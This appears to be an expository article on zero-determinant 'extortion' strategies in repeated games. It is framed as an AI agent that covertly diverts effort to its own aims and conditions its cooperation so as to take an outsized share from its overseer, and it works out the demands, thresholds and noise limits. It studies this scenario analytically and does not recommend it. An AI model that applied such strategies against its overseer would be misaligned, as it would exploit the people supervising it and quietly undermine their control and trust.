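# Can an agent that models its overseer extort it in repeated interaction?

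## What does it mean to extort an overseer in a repeated game?

A repeated game models two or more parties who face the same choice many times and can base each choice on earlier ones. Economists and biologists use such games to study behaviour such as price-fixing and cooperation among animals. *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) gave "extortion" a technical meaning: one player follows a fixed rule that makes its long-run gain a multiple, greater than one, of the other player's. The same mathematics would apply to an AI agent and its overseer, whether a person or an automated system, provided their interests are structured in a suitable way. An agent that knew how its overseer reacts might then take more than an even share of what the two produce together.

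### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each earns 3 (usually labeled R) if both cooperate and 1 (P) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 (T) and the cooperator earns 0 (S). A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two self-interested players therefore earn 1 each when they could have earned 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome from which neither player gains by changing its own move alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed the puzzle at the RAND Corporation in 1950, seem to have seen it as evidence against treating such equilibria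 as the natural solutions of games.

Repetition does not make cooperation feasible if both players know which round is the last. Both defect in that round because their moves can no longer affect a later one. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that cooperation becomes feasible when the players cannot anticipate how often they will meet. A player can then respond to a defection by defecting in the next round. The best-known rule of this kind, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

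The measure of success in a long game is the long-run average score, the average payoff per round over very many rounds. It depends only on how often each of the four outcomes occurs. Two players who both cooperate in half the rounds and both defect in the other half average 2 each.

A memory-one strategy chooses each move based only on the previous round. It is defined by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of that round: both players cooperated, only the other player defected, only the strategy's user defected, or both defected. Tit for tat is (1, 0, 1, 0). A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against the other player's strategy. In a single round, the best response is always to defect. Against tit for tat in a long game, steady cooperation is a best response because it earns 3 per round, while alternating between defecting and cooperating earns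 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5.

### An oversight case

Suppose an AI agent works for an overseer over many periods. In each period, the overseer grants or withholds latitude, such as wider permissions or a larger budget. At the same time, the agent either works fully for the overseer or diverts some effort to an aim of its own. The overseer cooperates by granting latitude, and the agent cooperates by working fully. Each cell below gives the agent's payoff first.

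| | Overseer grants latitude | Overseer withholds latitude |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works fully | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent works partly for itself | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoff in the top right cell is the least obvious assumption. An overseer that withholds latitude from a fully working agent earns 5, because it gets the work without the drawbacks or risks of granting latitude. Many real supervisors would prefer to trust an honest worker, and with those preferences the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The game is a model, and how well it fits the oversight of real AI systems is better considered after the mathematics and experiments.

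Published models of oversight tend to start from payoffs more favorable to the overseer. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) also have both sides move at once, with the agent choosing to act alone or ask and the human choosing to trust or oversee. A designer sets the costs and penalties, and the paper gives conditions under which an agent that gains from acting more autonomously cannot make the human worse off. The payoffs in the table above do allow the agent to gain while the overseer loses. If the agent switches from full to partial work under latitude, it gains 2 and the overseer loses 3.

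### Extortion without a threat

An extortionate strategy enforces the following relation between the long-run averages:

agent's score − 1 = χ × (overseer's score − 1)

The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an example with χ = 2, known as EXTORT-2. In the oversight case it looks like this:

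| What happened last period | Chance that the agent works fully next |
|---|---|
| Latitude granted, full work | 7/8 |
| Latitude withheld, full work | 7/16 |
| Latitude granted, partial work | 3/8 |
| Latitude withheld, partial work | 0 |

An overseer that always grants latitude gets full work in three periods out of four. It averages 2.25 and the agent averages 3.5, so the agent's gain over 1 is exactly twice the overseer's. An overseer that always withholds latitude drives both averages to 1, which also satisfies the equation. So does every other overseer strategy, because the agent can force a determinant to zero. The highest average the overseer can reach is 2.25, so its best response is to grant latitude every time.

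The everyday sense of extortion is different and involves a threat. Daniel Ellsberg, in a 1959 lecture that RAND printed as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), described a game in which a victim resists or complies and a threatener accepts or punishes. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the victim has reason to doubt the threat. In an example from the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself. She will press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

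Unlike Bob, the overseer facing EXTORT-2 receives no demand and may never notice a pattern. Refusing could leave Bob far below where he started, but if the overseer refuses to cooperate, its payoff falls only to 1, since constant defection guarantees at least that much. Safety tests in which language models write blackmail messages concern Alice's kind of extortion. Ellsberg's difficulty still applies to the overseer's case, because an agent that answers every refusal by withholding its work also keeps its own payoff near 1, and the overseer might reasonably wonder how long it will continue.

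Whether EXTORT-2 counts as extortion depends on the baseline. *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes extortion from trade by whether the victim ends up worse off than under some default, and acknowledges that the default can be hard to determine. The compliant overseer gets 0.75 less per period than under mutual cooperation but 1.25 more than under mutual defection, so by the second baseline the arrangement looks like a trade on unfavorable terms. The technical definition avoids this ambiguity by fixing the baseline at mutual defection and depends only on how the two sides divide the gains above it.

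### Commitment and the Stackelberg value

The agent in this example has committed to a way of behaving and leaves the overseer to adapt. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that the ability to commit, used carefully, generally strengthens the party that has it, and warns that AI agents that can make credible promises may also be able to make credible threats.

Game theorists measure the benefit with the Stackelberg value, which *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) defines for a single round. One player publicly commits to a mixed action, a set of probabilities over its moves, and the other player picks a best response. The Stackelberg value is the most the committing player can earn this way. It is never lower than that player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium.

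A different small game shows where the agent's extra payoff comes from. An agent either works honestly or cuts corners, and an overseer either trusts it or checks it. The overseer earns 1 for trusting honest work or checking bad work, and 0 otherwise. The agent earns 2 if it is honest and trusted, 3 if it cuts corners and is trusted, 0 if it is honest and checked, and 1 if it cuts corners and is checked. In a single round, cutting corners earns the agent more whatever the overseer does, so without commitment the overseer checks and the agent earns 1. If the agent can commit to being honest half the time, trusting becomes as good for the overseer as checking. If the overseer then chooses to trust, the agent averages 2.5. Being honest more often would lower the agent's average, and being honest less often would lead the overseer to check.

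In the prisoner's dilemma the same calculation yields only 1, because defecting is the overseer's best response to any mix of moves the agent could play in a single round. EXTORT-2 earns 3.5 from a compliant overseer because the agent commits to a rule for the whole repeated game, under which its future work depends on the overseer's present choice. The overseer will see a reason to cooperate if it tracks how its long-run score changes with its overall behaviour, but not if it judges its options against the agent's individual moves.

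### Enforcement, compliance and profit

Press and Dyson state in their abstract that a player who knows of these strategies can either fix the opponent's score or enforce an extortionate relation between the two scores. An "evolutionary" opponent does best to give in to the extortion. Only an opponent with a "theory of mind" can do better, and the game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a split and the other accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing.

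Press and Dyson use "evolutionary player" to mean one that adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without explicitly considering the other side's score or strategy. A player with a theory of mind recognizes that the other side has its own strategy and can change it. The mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected to the term "evolutionary" in an online discussion, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), because evolution happens to populations and a single player of this kind only adapts. Press and Dyson simulated a version that changes its whole strategy in small steps that raise its long-run score. "Payoff-climbing learner" is a more exact name for this version, which machine-learning papers call a naive learner.

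The abstract moves quickly from what the agent can enforce to how the overseer will respond. It makes three separate claims, and one could be true of an agent without the others being true.

Enforcement is the claim that the agent can hold the two long-run average scores to the chosen line. This is a theorem, and it is true regardless of the overseer's motives or intelligence.

Compliance is the prediction that the overseer will move up the line by cooperating more. It may hold for a learner that adjusts its behaviour to increase its payoff, but it may fail for a person who resents the terms.

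The profit claim is that the agent ends up with more than the 3 per round it would have got from mutual cooperation. Partial compliance by the overseer may not be enough for this. Under EXTORT-2 the agent's score is twice the overseer's minus 1, so the agent gets more than 3 only if the overseer averages more than 2, and the most the overseer can average is 2.25. If the overseer complies partially and averages 1.6, the agent gets 2.2, which is more than the overseer gets but less than the agent would have got if both had cooperated.

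The mathematician Mike Shulman's blog post *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) similarly argues that a strategy can outscore its opponent without scoring well. Shulman cites a computer tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin in which EXTORT-2 came second in matches won but second from last in total points. Constant defection won the most matches and scored the fewest points. Many of the opponents in that tournament followed fixed rules, so we can infer little from the result about an overseer that learns.

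### What the agent may know

"Modelling the overseer" can mean knowing the overseer's payoffs, its current strategy, or its update rule, which is how it changes its behaviour in response to results.

An agent needs to know the payoffs to build an extortionate strategy, because the equation it wants to enforce includes the overseer's score, but it may not know them. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a human who privately knows how much she values each outcome. In one example, a warehouse robot sees whether a stack topples or a pick goes faster, but it doesn't know how the operator weighs safety against speed. It learns about her preferences mainly from what she overrides after it asks. The robot and the operator share a single reward in this model, so neither can score higher than the other. An agent with its own aims and the same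 gap in its knowledge would have to base an extortionate strategy on a guess about the overseer's payoffs.

An agent that knows the overseer's current strategy can work out how to respond now. If the overseer always grants latitude, partial work earns the agent 5 each period, but full work is the better policy against tit for tat. This knowledge is out of date as soon as the overseer changes strategy.

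An agent that knows the overseer's update rule can predict how its moves will change the overseer's later behavior and choose them accordingly. Enforcement does not require this knowledge. According to Press and Dyson, an agent facing an evolutionary opponent can leave its strategy running and "go to lunch", but one facing an opponent with a theory of mind should watch for signs of refusal. The update rule matters for the other two claims because it determines whether the overseer will comply and how much the agent loses while waiting.

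Predicting an overseer more accurately does not always help an agent extort them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that humans have the advantage over an AI system that predicts them perfectly but is opaque to them. A person can commit to refusing, and the system will correctly predict that they will refuse.

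## How can a fixed strategy tie both players' scores together?

The proof that an agent can enforce a relation between the two scores starts by counting the agent's own switches between full and partial work. An agent that has switched from full to partial work cannot do so again until it has switched back, so the numbers of switches in the two directions never differ by more than one, however long the game lasts. This is true whatever the overseer does, and an agent that chooses its switching probabilities carefully can use it to constrain what both sides earn.

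### Balancing the switches

The proof needs a symbol for how often each outcome occurs in the long run and another for what the agent does next.

| Outcome of a period | Long-run share of periods | Chance of full work next | Agent's payoff | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude granted, full work | v₁ | p₁ | 3 | 3 |
| Latitude withheld, full work | v₂ | p₂ | 0 | 5 |
| Latitude granted, partial work | v₃ | p₃ | 5 | 0 |
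| Latitude withheld, partial work | v₄ | p₄ | 1 | 1 |

The agent switches from full to partial work in a share (1 − p₁)v₁ + (1 − p₂)v₂ of all periods. It switches back in a share p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. In the long run these must be equal, so

(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0.

The formal proof uses expected values. Let c(n) be the probability that the agent works fully in period n. The expected change, c(n+1) − c(n), equals the left side of the equation, with the outcome probabilities for period n in place of the long-run shares. When we add these changes over N periods, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving c(N+1) − c(1). Both terms are probabilities, so the total lies between −1 and 1. Dividing it by N gives the average change per period, which approaches zero as N grows.

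Game theorists call this Akin's lemma, after the mathematician Ethan Akin. In *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012, revised 2013), Akin credits the proof to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund. Their *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (2013) adapted a method from a 1997 paper by Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund.

Every memory-one strategy constrains the outcome shares in this way except (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats its user's own last move forever. *Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies* (2020) lists the constraints for the sixteen strategies that involve no chance. Tit for tat, for example, gives v₂ = v₃, which means that in the long run each player is the lone cooperator as often as the other.

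To constrain the scores, the agent has to match the four coefficients in the equation to the payoffs. Write S_X = (3, 0, 5, 1) for the agent's payoffs and S_Y = (3, 5, 0, 1) for the overseer's, in the order of the table. Suppose the agent picks three numbers α, β and γ and sets

(p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄) = αS_X + βS_Y + γ,

with γ added to every entry. Multiplying each payoff by the share of periods in which it occurs and adding up gives a player's long-run average score, s_X for the agent and s_Y for the overseer. Akin's lemma therefore becomes

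αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0.

This is the zero-determinant theorem. The agent has chosen a straight line, and the two long-run scores must lie on it.

Few strategies have this property. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a condition that Hilbe and colleagues derive reduces to 3(1 − p₁) + 2p₃ = 2(1 − p₂) + p₄. An agent that picks its four probabilities at random is very unlikely to satisfy it. Akin shows that for any other memory-one strategy, the relation between the scores also depends on the share of periods in which exactly one side cooperates. The overseer can influence that share, so the scores need not fall on a single line.

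### An extortion factor of three

Press and Dyson give the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) as an example with an extortion factor of 3. To construct it, they measure each player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 and subtract three times the overseer's gain from the agent's. They then divide by 26 to make the results small enough to serve as probabilities.

| Last period | Agent's gain minus 3 × overseer's | Divided by 26 | Chance of full work next |
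|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude granted, full work | 2 − 6 = −4 | −2/13 | 1 − 2/13 = 11/13 |
| Latitude withheld, full work | −1 − 12 = −13 | −1/2 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
| Latitude granted, partial work | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Latitude withheld, partial work | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent in effect adjusts how often it works fully according to how far the last period's scores were from the three-to-one split. Mutual cooperation leaves it 4 points short, so it stops working fully 2 times in 13. Working fully without latitude leaves it 13 points short, and it stops half the time. Partial work under latitude puts it 7 points ahead, and it goes back to full work about a quarter of the time.

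If the overseer always grants latitude, only two outcomes occur, and switches between them balance when (2/13)v₁ = (7/26)v₃. The agent then works fully in 7/11 of periods and partly for itself in 4/11. It averages (7/11) × 3 + (4/11) × 5 = 41/11, or about 3.73. The overseer earns 3 in the same 7/11 of periods and nothing in the rest, for an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The agent's gain above 1 is 30/11 and the overseer's is 10/11, a ratio of exactly three.

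Against an overseer that always withholds latitude, the agent may work fully for a few periods, but once it stops it never resumes, because p₄ is zero. Both sides end up with a score of 1. The agent's gain is still three times the overseer's, since both gains are zero.

The same calculation works for less regular overseers:

| Overseer's behavior | Agent's average | Overseer's average |
|---|---|---|
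| Always grants latitude | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Grants it twice, withholds it once, and repeats | 3.05 | 1.68 |
| Decides by a fair coin toss | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Copies the agent's last move (tit for tat) | 1 | 1 |
| Always withholds latitude | 1 | 1 |

The agent's gain is three times the overseer's in every row. The agent earns more than the 3 from mutual cooperation only if the overseer averages more than 1.67, and the overseer that withholds latitude every third period averages only slightly more than that. The χ = 3 strategy has become a standard test opponent. For example, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (2025) includes it, as ZDExtort3, among the fixed strategies used to evaluate learning agents.

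A result about long-run averages doesn't limit how far the scores can stray from the line over a finite number of periods. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) finds a limit by keeping the total from the proof instead of dividing it by N. For the strategy above, the expected value of the agent's total gain minus three times the overseer's total gain stays within 26 points of zero, however many periods they play. After 1,000 periods, the expected average per period is therefore within 0.026 points of zero.

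An overseer that always withholds latitude can reach this limit. If the agent opens with full work, it continues for two periods on average before it stops for good, and each of those periods leaves the agent 13 points short. The overseer therefore gains a little at the start but cannot do so again.

The number 26 is partly the agent's choice. Dividing by 13 instead would give (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), which enforces the same line with half the maximum deviation. If the agent divided by a very large number, it would hardly ever change its behavior and would take a long time to approach the line.

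### Where the determinant comes in

Press and Dyson reached the theorem by a different route. They first assumed that the overseer also follows a memory-one strategy. The two strategies then determine the probability that each of the four outcomes in one round is followed by each of the four in the next. These sixteen probabilities form a matrix M. Applying M to the long-run shares v leaves them unchanged, so v(M − I) = 0, where I is the identity matrix.

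A determinant is a number calculated from a square matrix, and it is zero whenever two columns are identical. Cramer's rule, a standard result about determinants, gives v in terms of the first three columns of M − I. For any four numbers f, the sum v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + v₃f₃ + v₄f₄ is therefore proportional to the determinant of a matrix with those three columns and f as the fourth. If f is S_X, for example, the sum is the agent's score.

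Adding one column to another does not change a determinant. The first column of M contains the probabilities of moving to mutual cooperation, and the second contains the probabilities of moving to the outcome in which only the agent cooperates. Their sum is the probability that the agent cooperates, and the overseer's probabilities cancel out. In M − I, the same addition turns the second column into (p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄), which the agent alone controls.

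This column is the list of expected changes in Akin's lemma. The agent can choose its strategy so that the column equals αS_X + βS_Y + γ. If f is set to the same expression, two columns are identical and the determinant is zero, so αs_X + βs_Y + γ must be zero too. This is why Press and Dyson called these strategies "zero-determinant". Shulman was astonished that decades of research on the game had missed an argument that needs only undergraduate linear algebra.

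The shorter proof also covers some cases in which the determinant formula fails. To turn the sum into a score, Press and Dyson divide by a second determinant, which can be zero when the long-run outcome depends on the opening moves. For example, two tit-for-tat players who open by cooperating earn 3 each per round, but if one opens by defecting, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 each. The determinant formula is undefined for this pair, but Akin's lemma still implies that their scores are equal in both cases.

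### Why the overseer cannot leave the line

The overseer's strategy enters Akin's lemma only through the outcome shares. By changing those shares, the overseer can move both scores along the line but not off it. The agent needs to know only the payoffs and what happened in the last period.

A longer memory does not help the overseer. The overseer that grants latitude twice and then withholds it once has to remember two of its own moves. Against the χ = 3 agent, it grants latitude again in 41 out of 108 cases after full work under latitude, in 60 out of 107 cases after partial work under latitude, and always after withholding latitude. A second overseer that remembered only the last period and granted latitude at random with these probabilities would produce exactly the same average scores for both sides.

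Press and Dyson prove that, against a given memory-one agent, any overseer strategy with a longer memory has a memory-one equivalent. The agent's next move depends only on the last outcome, so anything else the overseer takes into account has the same effect on the agent as randomness in the overseer's moves.

Changing strategy quickly does not help the overseer either. Press and Dyson considered an overseer that changes its strategy as often as every move to keep the game from settling down. They show that the results are the same as if it had followed one fixed strategy, made up of its average probability of cooperating after each outcome. Ueda considers an opponent that cooperates and defects in alternating stretches, each three times as long as the one before. Neither player's average score ever settles, but the weighted combination of scores that the agent controls still averages zero.

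These results depend on the agent keeping its strategy fixed. Press and Dyson acknowledge that the situation is less clear when the agent changes its strategy in response to the overseer. The agent can judge the overseer's behavior only from averages over time, and the overseer may be changing too, so they advise the agent to adjust slowly. Stewart and Plotkin (2013) point out in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that in evolving populations, a strategy's success also depends on how well its rivals do against each other, so the memory result alone does not determine its success there.

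Economists had reason to be less impressed than mathematicians by Press and Dyson's result, because they already had the folk theorems about repeated games between patient players. In these games, one player can propose almost any division that leaves both sides better off than mutual defection and threaten to defect forever if the other departs from it. A rational opponent will accept. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, describe the skeptical view that Press and Dyson had merely found simpler strategies with similar power. They reply that the folk theorems assume an opponent who wants to maximize its payoff, while the zero-determinant theorem assumes nothing about the opponent's motives.

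The reply is correct, but it matters less to an agent that wants a high score than to one that wants a fixed ratio. If the overseer refuses to cooperate on any terms, the agent scores 1 whether it threatened permanent defection or adopted an extortionate strategy.

### How much the agent can demand

The agent does best when the overseer always grants latitude. Suppose it works fully in a share c of periods against such an overseer. The overseer then averages 3c, and the agent averages 3c + 5(1 − c), or 5 − 2c. Setting the agent's gain equal to χ times the overseer's gives

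4 − 2c = χ(3c − 1), so c = (4 + χ)/(2 + 3χ).

The best scores are therefore

agent: (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ)

overseer: (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ).

The last column of the table below shows how much more the overseer earns by always granting latitude than by always withholding it.

| Extortion factor | Share of full work | Agent's best score | Overseer's best score | Overseer's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
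| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 4.31 | 1.03 | 0.03 |

As χ grows, the agent's best score approaches 13/3 (about 4.33) and the overseer's approaches 1. The agent cannot score higher because it has to work fully at least a third of the time. If it did so any less often, an overseer that always granted latitude would average under 1 and would do better to withhold it.

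Full cooperation remains the overseer's best response at every finite χ, but the reward for it becomes very small as χ grows. Raising χ from 3 to 10 adds 0.40 to the agent's best score and removes about two thirds of the overseer's gain from cooperating. Suppose granting latitude also carried a risk, missing from the payoff table, equivalent to the overseer losing 0.4 per period. The overseer would still do better by always granting latitude than by always withholding it at χ = 5, but not at χ = 10. A greedier agent therefore gains little from its extra demands and has much more to lose if it misjudges the overseer's payoffs.

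### Setting the overseer's score

Extortionate strategies are only one kind of zero-determinant strategy, and two simple overseer strategies limit which lines any of them can enforce. If the overseer always withholds latitude, the agent earns at most 1 and the overseer at least 1. If the overseer always grants latitude, the agent earns at least 3 and the overseer at most 3. Any line the agent enforces has to be compatible with both sets of limits.

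The agent therefore cannot fix its own score, since no number is both at most 1 and at least 3, and it always depends on the overseer for a high score. Press and Dyson also showed this algebraically. The only candidate strategy with valid probabilities was (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats the agent's own last move and enforces nothing.

The agent can, however, fix the overseer's score at any level from 1 to 3. Ueda's example, the strategy (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3), sets it at 2. If the overseer always grants latitude, the agent works fully two thirds of the time, and the overseer averages 2. If the overseer always withholds latitude, the agent works fully a quarter of the time, and the overseer gets 5 in those periods and 1 in the others, which also averages 2. In Ueda's simulation against an opponent that moved at random, the opponent's total stayed within 3 points of twice the number of rounds, as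 the theorem requires.

Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had already described such strategies in 1997 and called them equalizers. When the agent uses one, the overseer neither gains nor loses by any of its choices, but the agent's own average score varies from 3.67 if the overseer always grants latitude to 0.75 if it always withholds it. An agent that fixed the overseer's score and never changed it could not encourage the behavior it wanted.

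Press and Dyson suggest that the agent could instead vary the score it sets for the overseer. It might raise or lower that score according to some property of the overseer's last thousand moves, such as how rarely the overseer had withheld latitude twice in a row. An overseer that adjusted its behavior to raise its score would then learn whatever habit the agent had chosen to reward. A single fixed strategy can't do this, because the agent has to watch the overseer and respond.

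### Tit for tat and generous strategies

With an extortion factor of 1, the agent's gain equals the overseer's. Dividing by 5 in the earlier construction gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which is tit for tat. The best-known strategy for sustaining cooperation is thus the limiting case of extortion. Tit for tat guarantees equal scores but not good ones, since two players who defect forever also score the same.

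Generous strategies measure both scores from mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection. They enforce

3 − agent's score = χ × (3 − overseer's score),

with χ greater than one, so the agent bears the larger share of any shortfall. Shulman gives a general formula for such a strategy, and with χ = 2 it produces (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4). The agent always works fully after a period in which the overseer granted latitude. After a period in which the overseer withheld it, the agent works fully one time in eight if it did so before and one time in four if it did not.

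If the overseer always grants this agent latitude, both earn 3. If the overseer always withholds it, the overseer averages 17/9 (about 1.89) and the agent averages 7/9 (about 0.78). The overseer then falls short of 3 by 10/9, and the agent falls short by 20/9, twice as much. The agent earns less than it could have guaranteed itself by never working fully.

In this comparison, the generous strategy gives the overseer a slightly weaker incentive to cooperate than extortion does. Moving from constant refusal to full cooperation gains the overseer 1.11 per period under the generous strategy and 1.25 under EXTORT-2, which has the same factor. The overseer still earns more with the generous agent whether it refuses or cooperates, with a range of 1.89 to 3 instead of 1 to 2.25. A payoff-maximizing overseer would cooperate fully with either agent, so the agent would earn half a point more per period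 from extortion.

The generous agent scores higher than the extortionate one when each plays against its own kind. Hilbe and colleagues explain in *Partners or rivals?* that the line a zero-determinant strategy enforces crosses the line of equal scores at the payoff the strategy earns against its own copy, which is 1 for an extortionate strategy and 3 for a generous one. A generous strategy came first in the computer tournament where EXTORT-2 came second from last in total points. Stewart and Plotkin later simulated populations whose members copied successful strategies, and found that generous strategies replaced extortionate ones in all but the smallest populations.

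## In which games and over what horizons does this control work?

The results so far are for a game that repeats forever, in which the agent sees every choice the overseer makes, each side has two actions, the payoffs are symmetric and both sides move at the same time. Real interactions between an agent and its overseer would break most of these conditions. Some of the conditions matter little, but others determine whether the agent can enforce anything.

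### Pushing the balance both ways

Ueda (2022), in *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, worked out which infinitely repeated games allow this kind of control. When the number of actions is finite, a player can use a zero-determinant strategy to hold a weighted combination of the scores at zero if and only if the player has one action that keeps the combination at or above zero and another that keeps it at or below zero, whatever the other players do.

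The agent in the oversight case meets this condition. With an extortion factor of 3, full work leaves the agent either 4 or 13 points short of the three-to-one split, and partial work leaves it either level or 7 points ahead. The overseer affects only how far the balance moves.

Rock-paper-scissors has no zero-determinant strategies. Every move can win, lose or tie, so no move keeps the combination of payoffs on one side of zero. A player who picks each move with probability one third still holds both expected scores at zero, and Ueda and Fujita (2025), in *Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games*, treat repeating one fixed mix as a special case of payoff control. But the other player then has the same expected score whatever it does, so it has no reason to concede anything.

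### Games that end

If the relationship continues after each period with probability λ, it lasts 1/(1 − λ) periods on average. Economists call λ the discount factor because the calculation is the same as for a player who values later payoffs less. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) gives a complete account of what one player can enforce in such games.

Their central condition is that the agent's next move must be able to correct the present period's deviation from the target relation:

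deviation now = ψ(current action) − λ × expected ψ(next action) − (1 − λ) × expected ψ(opening action)

Here ψ assigns a number to each of the agent's actions. If the equation holds after every possible outcome, the terms on the right cancel over the whole game, and the expected total deviation is zero. A version of the condition that uses the agent's probabilities instead of its individual moves is necessary and sufficient.

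To extort the overseer, the agent has to open with partial work. If it opened with full work, an overseer that always withheld latitude would gain a lead the agent could never close. We can then set ψ to zero for partial work, so that ψ for full work is the agent's average total shortfall, in points, from a period of full work onward. This total must be the same however the overseer behaves.

With a factor of 3, an overseer that withholds latitude puts the agent 13 points short at once, so the total shortfall must be at least 13. An overseer that grants latitude puts the agent only 4 points short per period, so even if the agent worked fully until the end, its total shortfall would be 4/(1 − λ) on average. This is at least 13 only if λ is at least 9/13, or about 0.69, so the relationship must last at least 3.25 periods on average.

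At this threshold the strategy is (1, 0, 7/9, 0). If the overseer always grants latitude, the agent starts with partial work, switches to full work with probability 7/9 each period, and never switches back. The weighted scores are 3.73 and 1.91, as in the endless game, but the agent takes all of its extra share near the start.

The general formula for an extortion factor χ, when R + P is no greater than S + T, is

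minimum λ = 1 − (χ − 1)(R − P) / [χT − S − (χ − 1)P].

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this becomes (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1).

| Extortion factor | Minimum λ | Minimum average length in periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.96 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 2.03 |

An agent can enforce a larger extortion factor in a shorter relationship. If the relationship lasts three periods on average, the agent cannot enforce an extortion factor below 3.5, and if it lasts two or fewer on average, the agent cannot extort at all. In short relationships, the agent can therefore make only harsh demands, which give the overseer the least reason to cooperate.

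At a factor of 1 the minimum λ is 1, so no strategy can guarantee exactly equal scores in a prisoner's dilemma that might end. Dimou and McAvoy prove this for symmetric games in general, except where a player can equalize the scores by repeating one fixed mix of actions. Tit for tat fails because an overseer that always withholds latitude takes a 5-point lead in the first period and keeps it. In a game that averages 100 periods, this lead is only 0.05 points per period.

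Ichinose and Masuda (2017), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, had already found all the memory-one strategies that enforce a linear relation between the two players' scores in a prisoner's dilemma of this kind. The only ones besides zero-determinant strategies cooperate with the same probability in every round, and they cannot extort. With the payoffs used here, the lines they enforce slope downward, so the overseer scores more when the agent scores less and does best by always withholding latitude.

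If both sides know which period is the last, the agent cannot hold the extortionate relation exactly, because it has no later move to correct a deviation in that period. It can still keep the total deviation within the fixed limit that Ueda derived. Getting the overseer to comply is harder, because cooperation unravels backward from a known last period.

### Longer memory and a test for any relation

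A longer memory would not let the agent enforce anything more. Dimou and McAvoy prove that if any strategy enforces a relation, however much of the history it uses, a simple one can enforce it too. The simple strategy varies the balance between two fixed mixes of actions, based on the overseer's last action and the probabilities the agent used in the last round. A complete record of the overseer's decisions might still help an AI agent predict whether the overseer will comply.

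The same paper gives a test that uses a table of how far each pair of actions departs from the desired relation, with one row for each of the agent's actions. The agent can enforce the relation, at least in an endless game, if some mix of the rows contains no negative number and some mix contains no positive number. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, can check this quickly even for large tables. It also finds the minimum λ and a strategy that enforces the relation.

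Mixing actions can let the agent exert this control in a shorter game. In one of the paper's examples, the rows are (4, 1) and (−1, 0). An agent that switches between the two actions needs a λ of at least 3/4, but one that switches between the second action and an equal mix of both needs only 2/3. Because the test allows mixes, it also admits some relations that Ueda's condition on single actions excludes. Ueda and Fujita arrived at the same test for games in which the players can observe each other's probabilities.

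### When the agent misreads the overseer

Real players misread each other's moves and make mistakes in carrying out their own. Most early work on zero-determinant strategies left out this noise, as Hao, Rong and Zhou pointed out in *Extortion under Uncertainty* (2014).

The agent cannot enforce the exact extortionate relation if it even rarely misreads whether the overseer gave it latitude. To enforce the relation, it must never return to full work after a period of partial work without latitude, but must sometimes return after partial work with latitude. If it occasionally confuses the two cases, it will sometimes return to full work after a period without latitude.

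An agent that sometimes misreads the overseer's choices can still enforce a similar relation, but from a higher baseline. In an endless game with a factor of 3, if the agent misreads the overseer's choice in one period out of twenty, the lowest baseline it can use rises from 1 to about 1.19.

| Overseer's behavior | Agent's average | Overseer's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always grants latitude | 3.66 | 2.01 |
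| Always withholds latitude | 0.97 | 1.12 |

The agent loses little of its profit from a compliant overseer, but it is no longer certain to score at least as much as the overseer.

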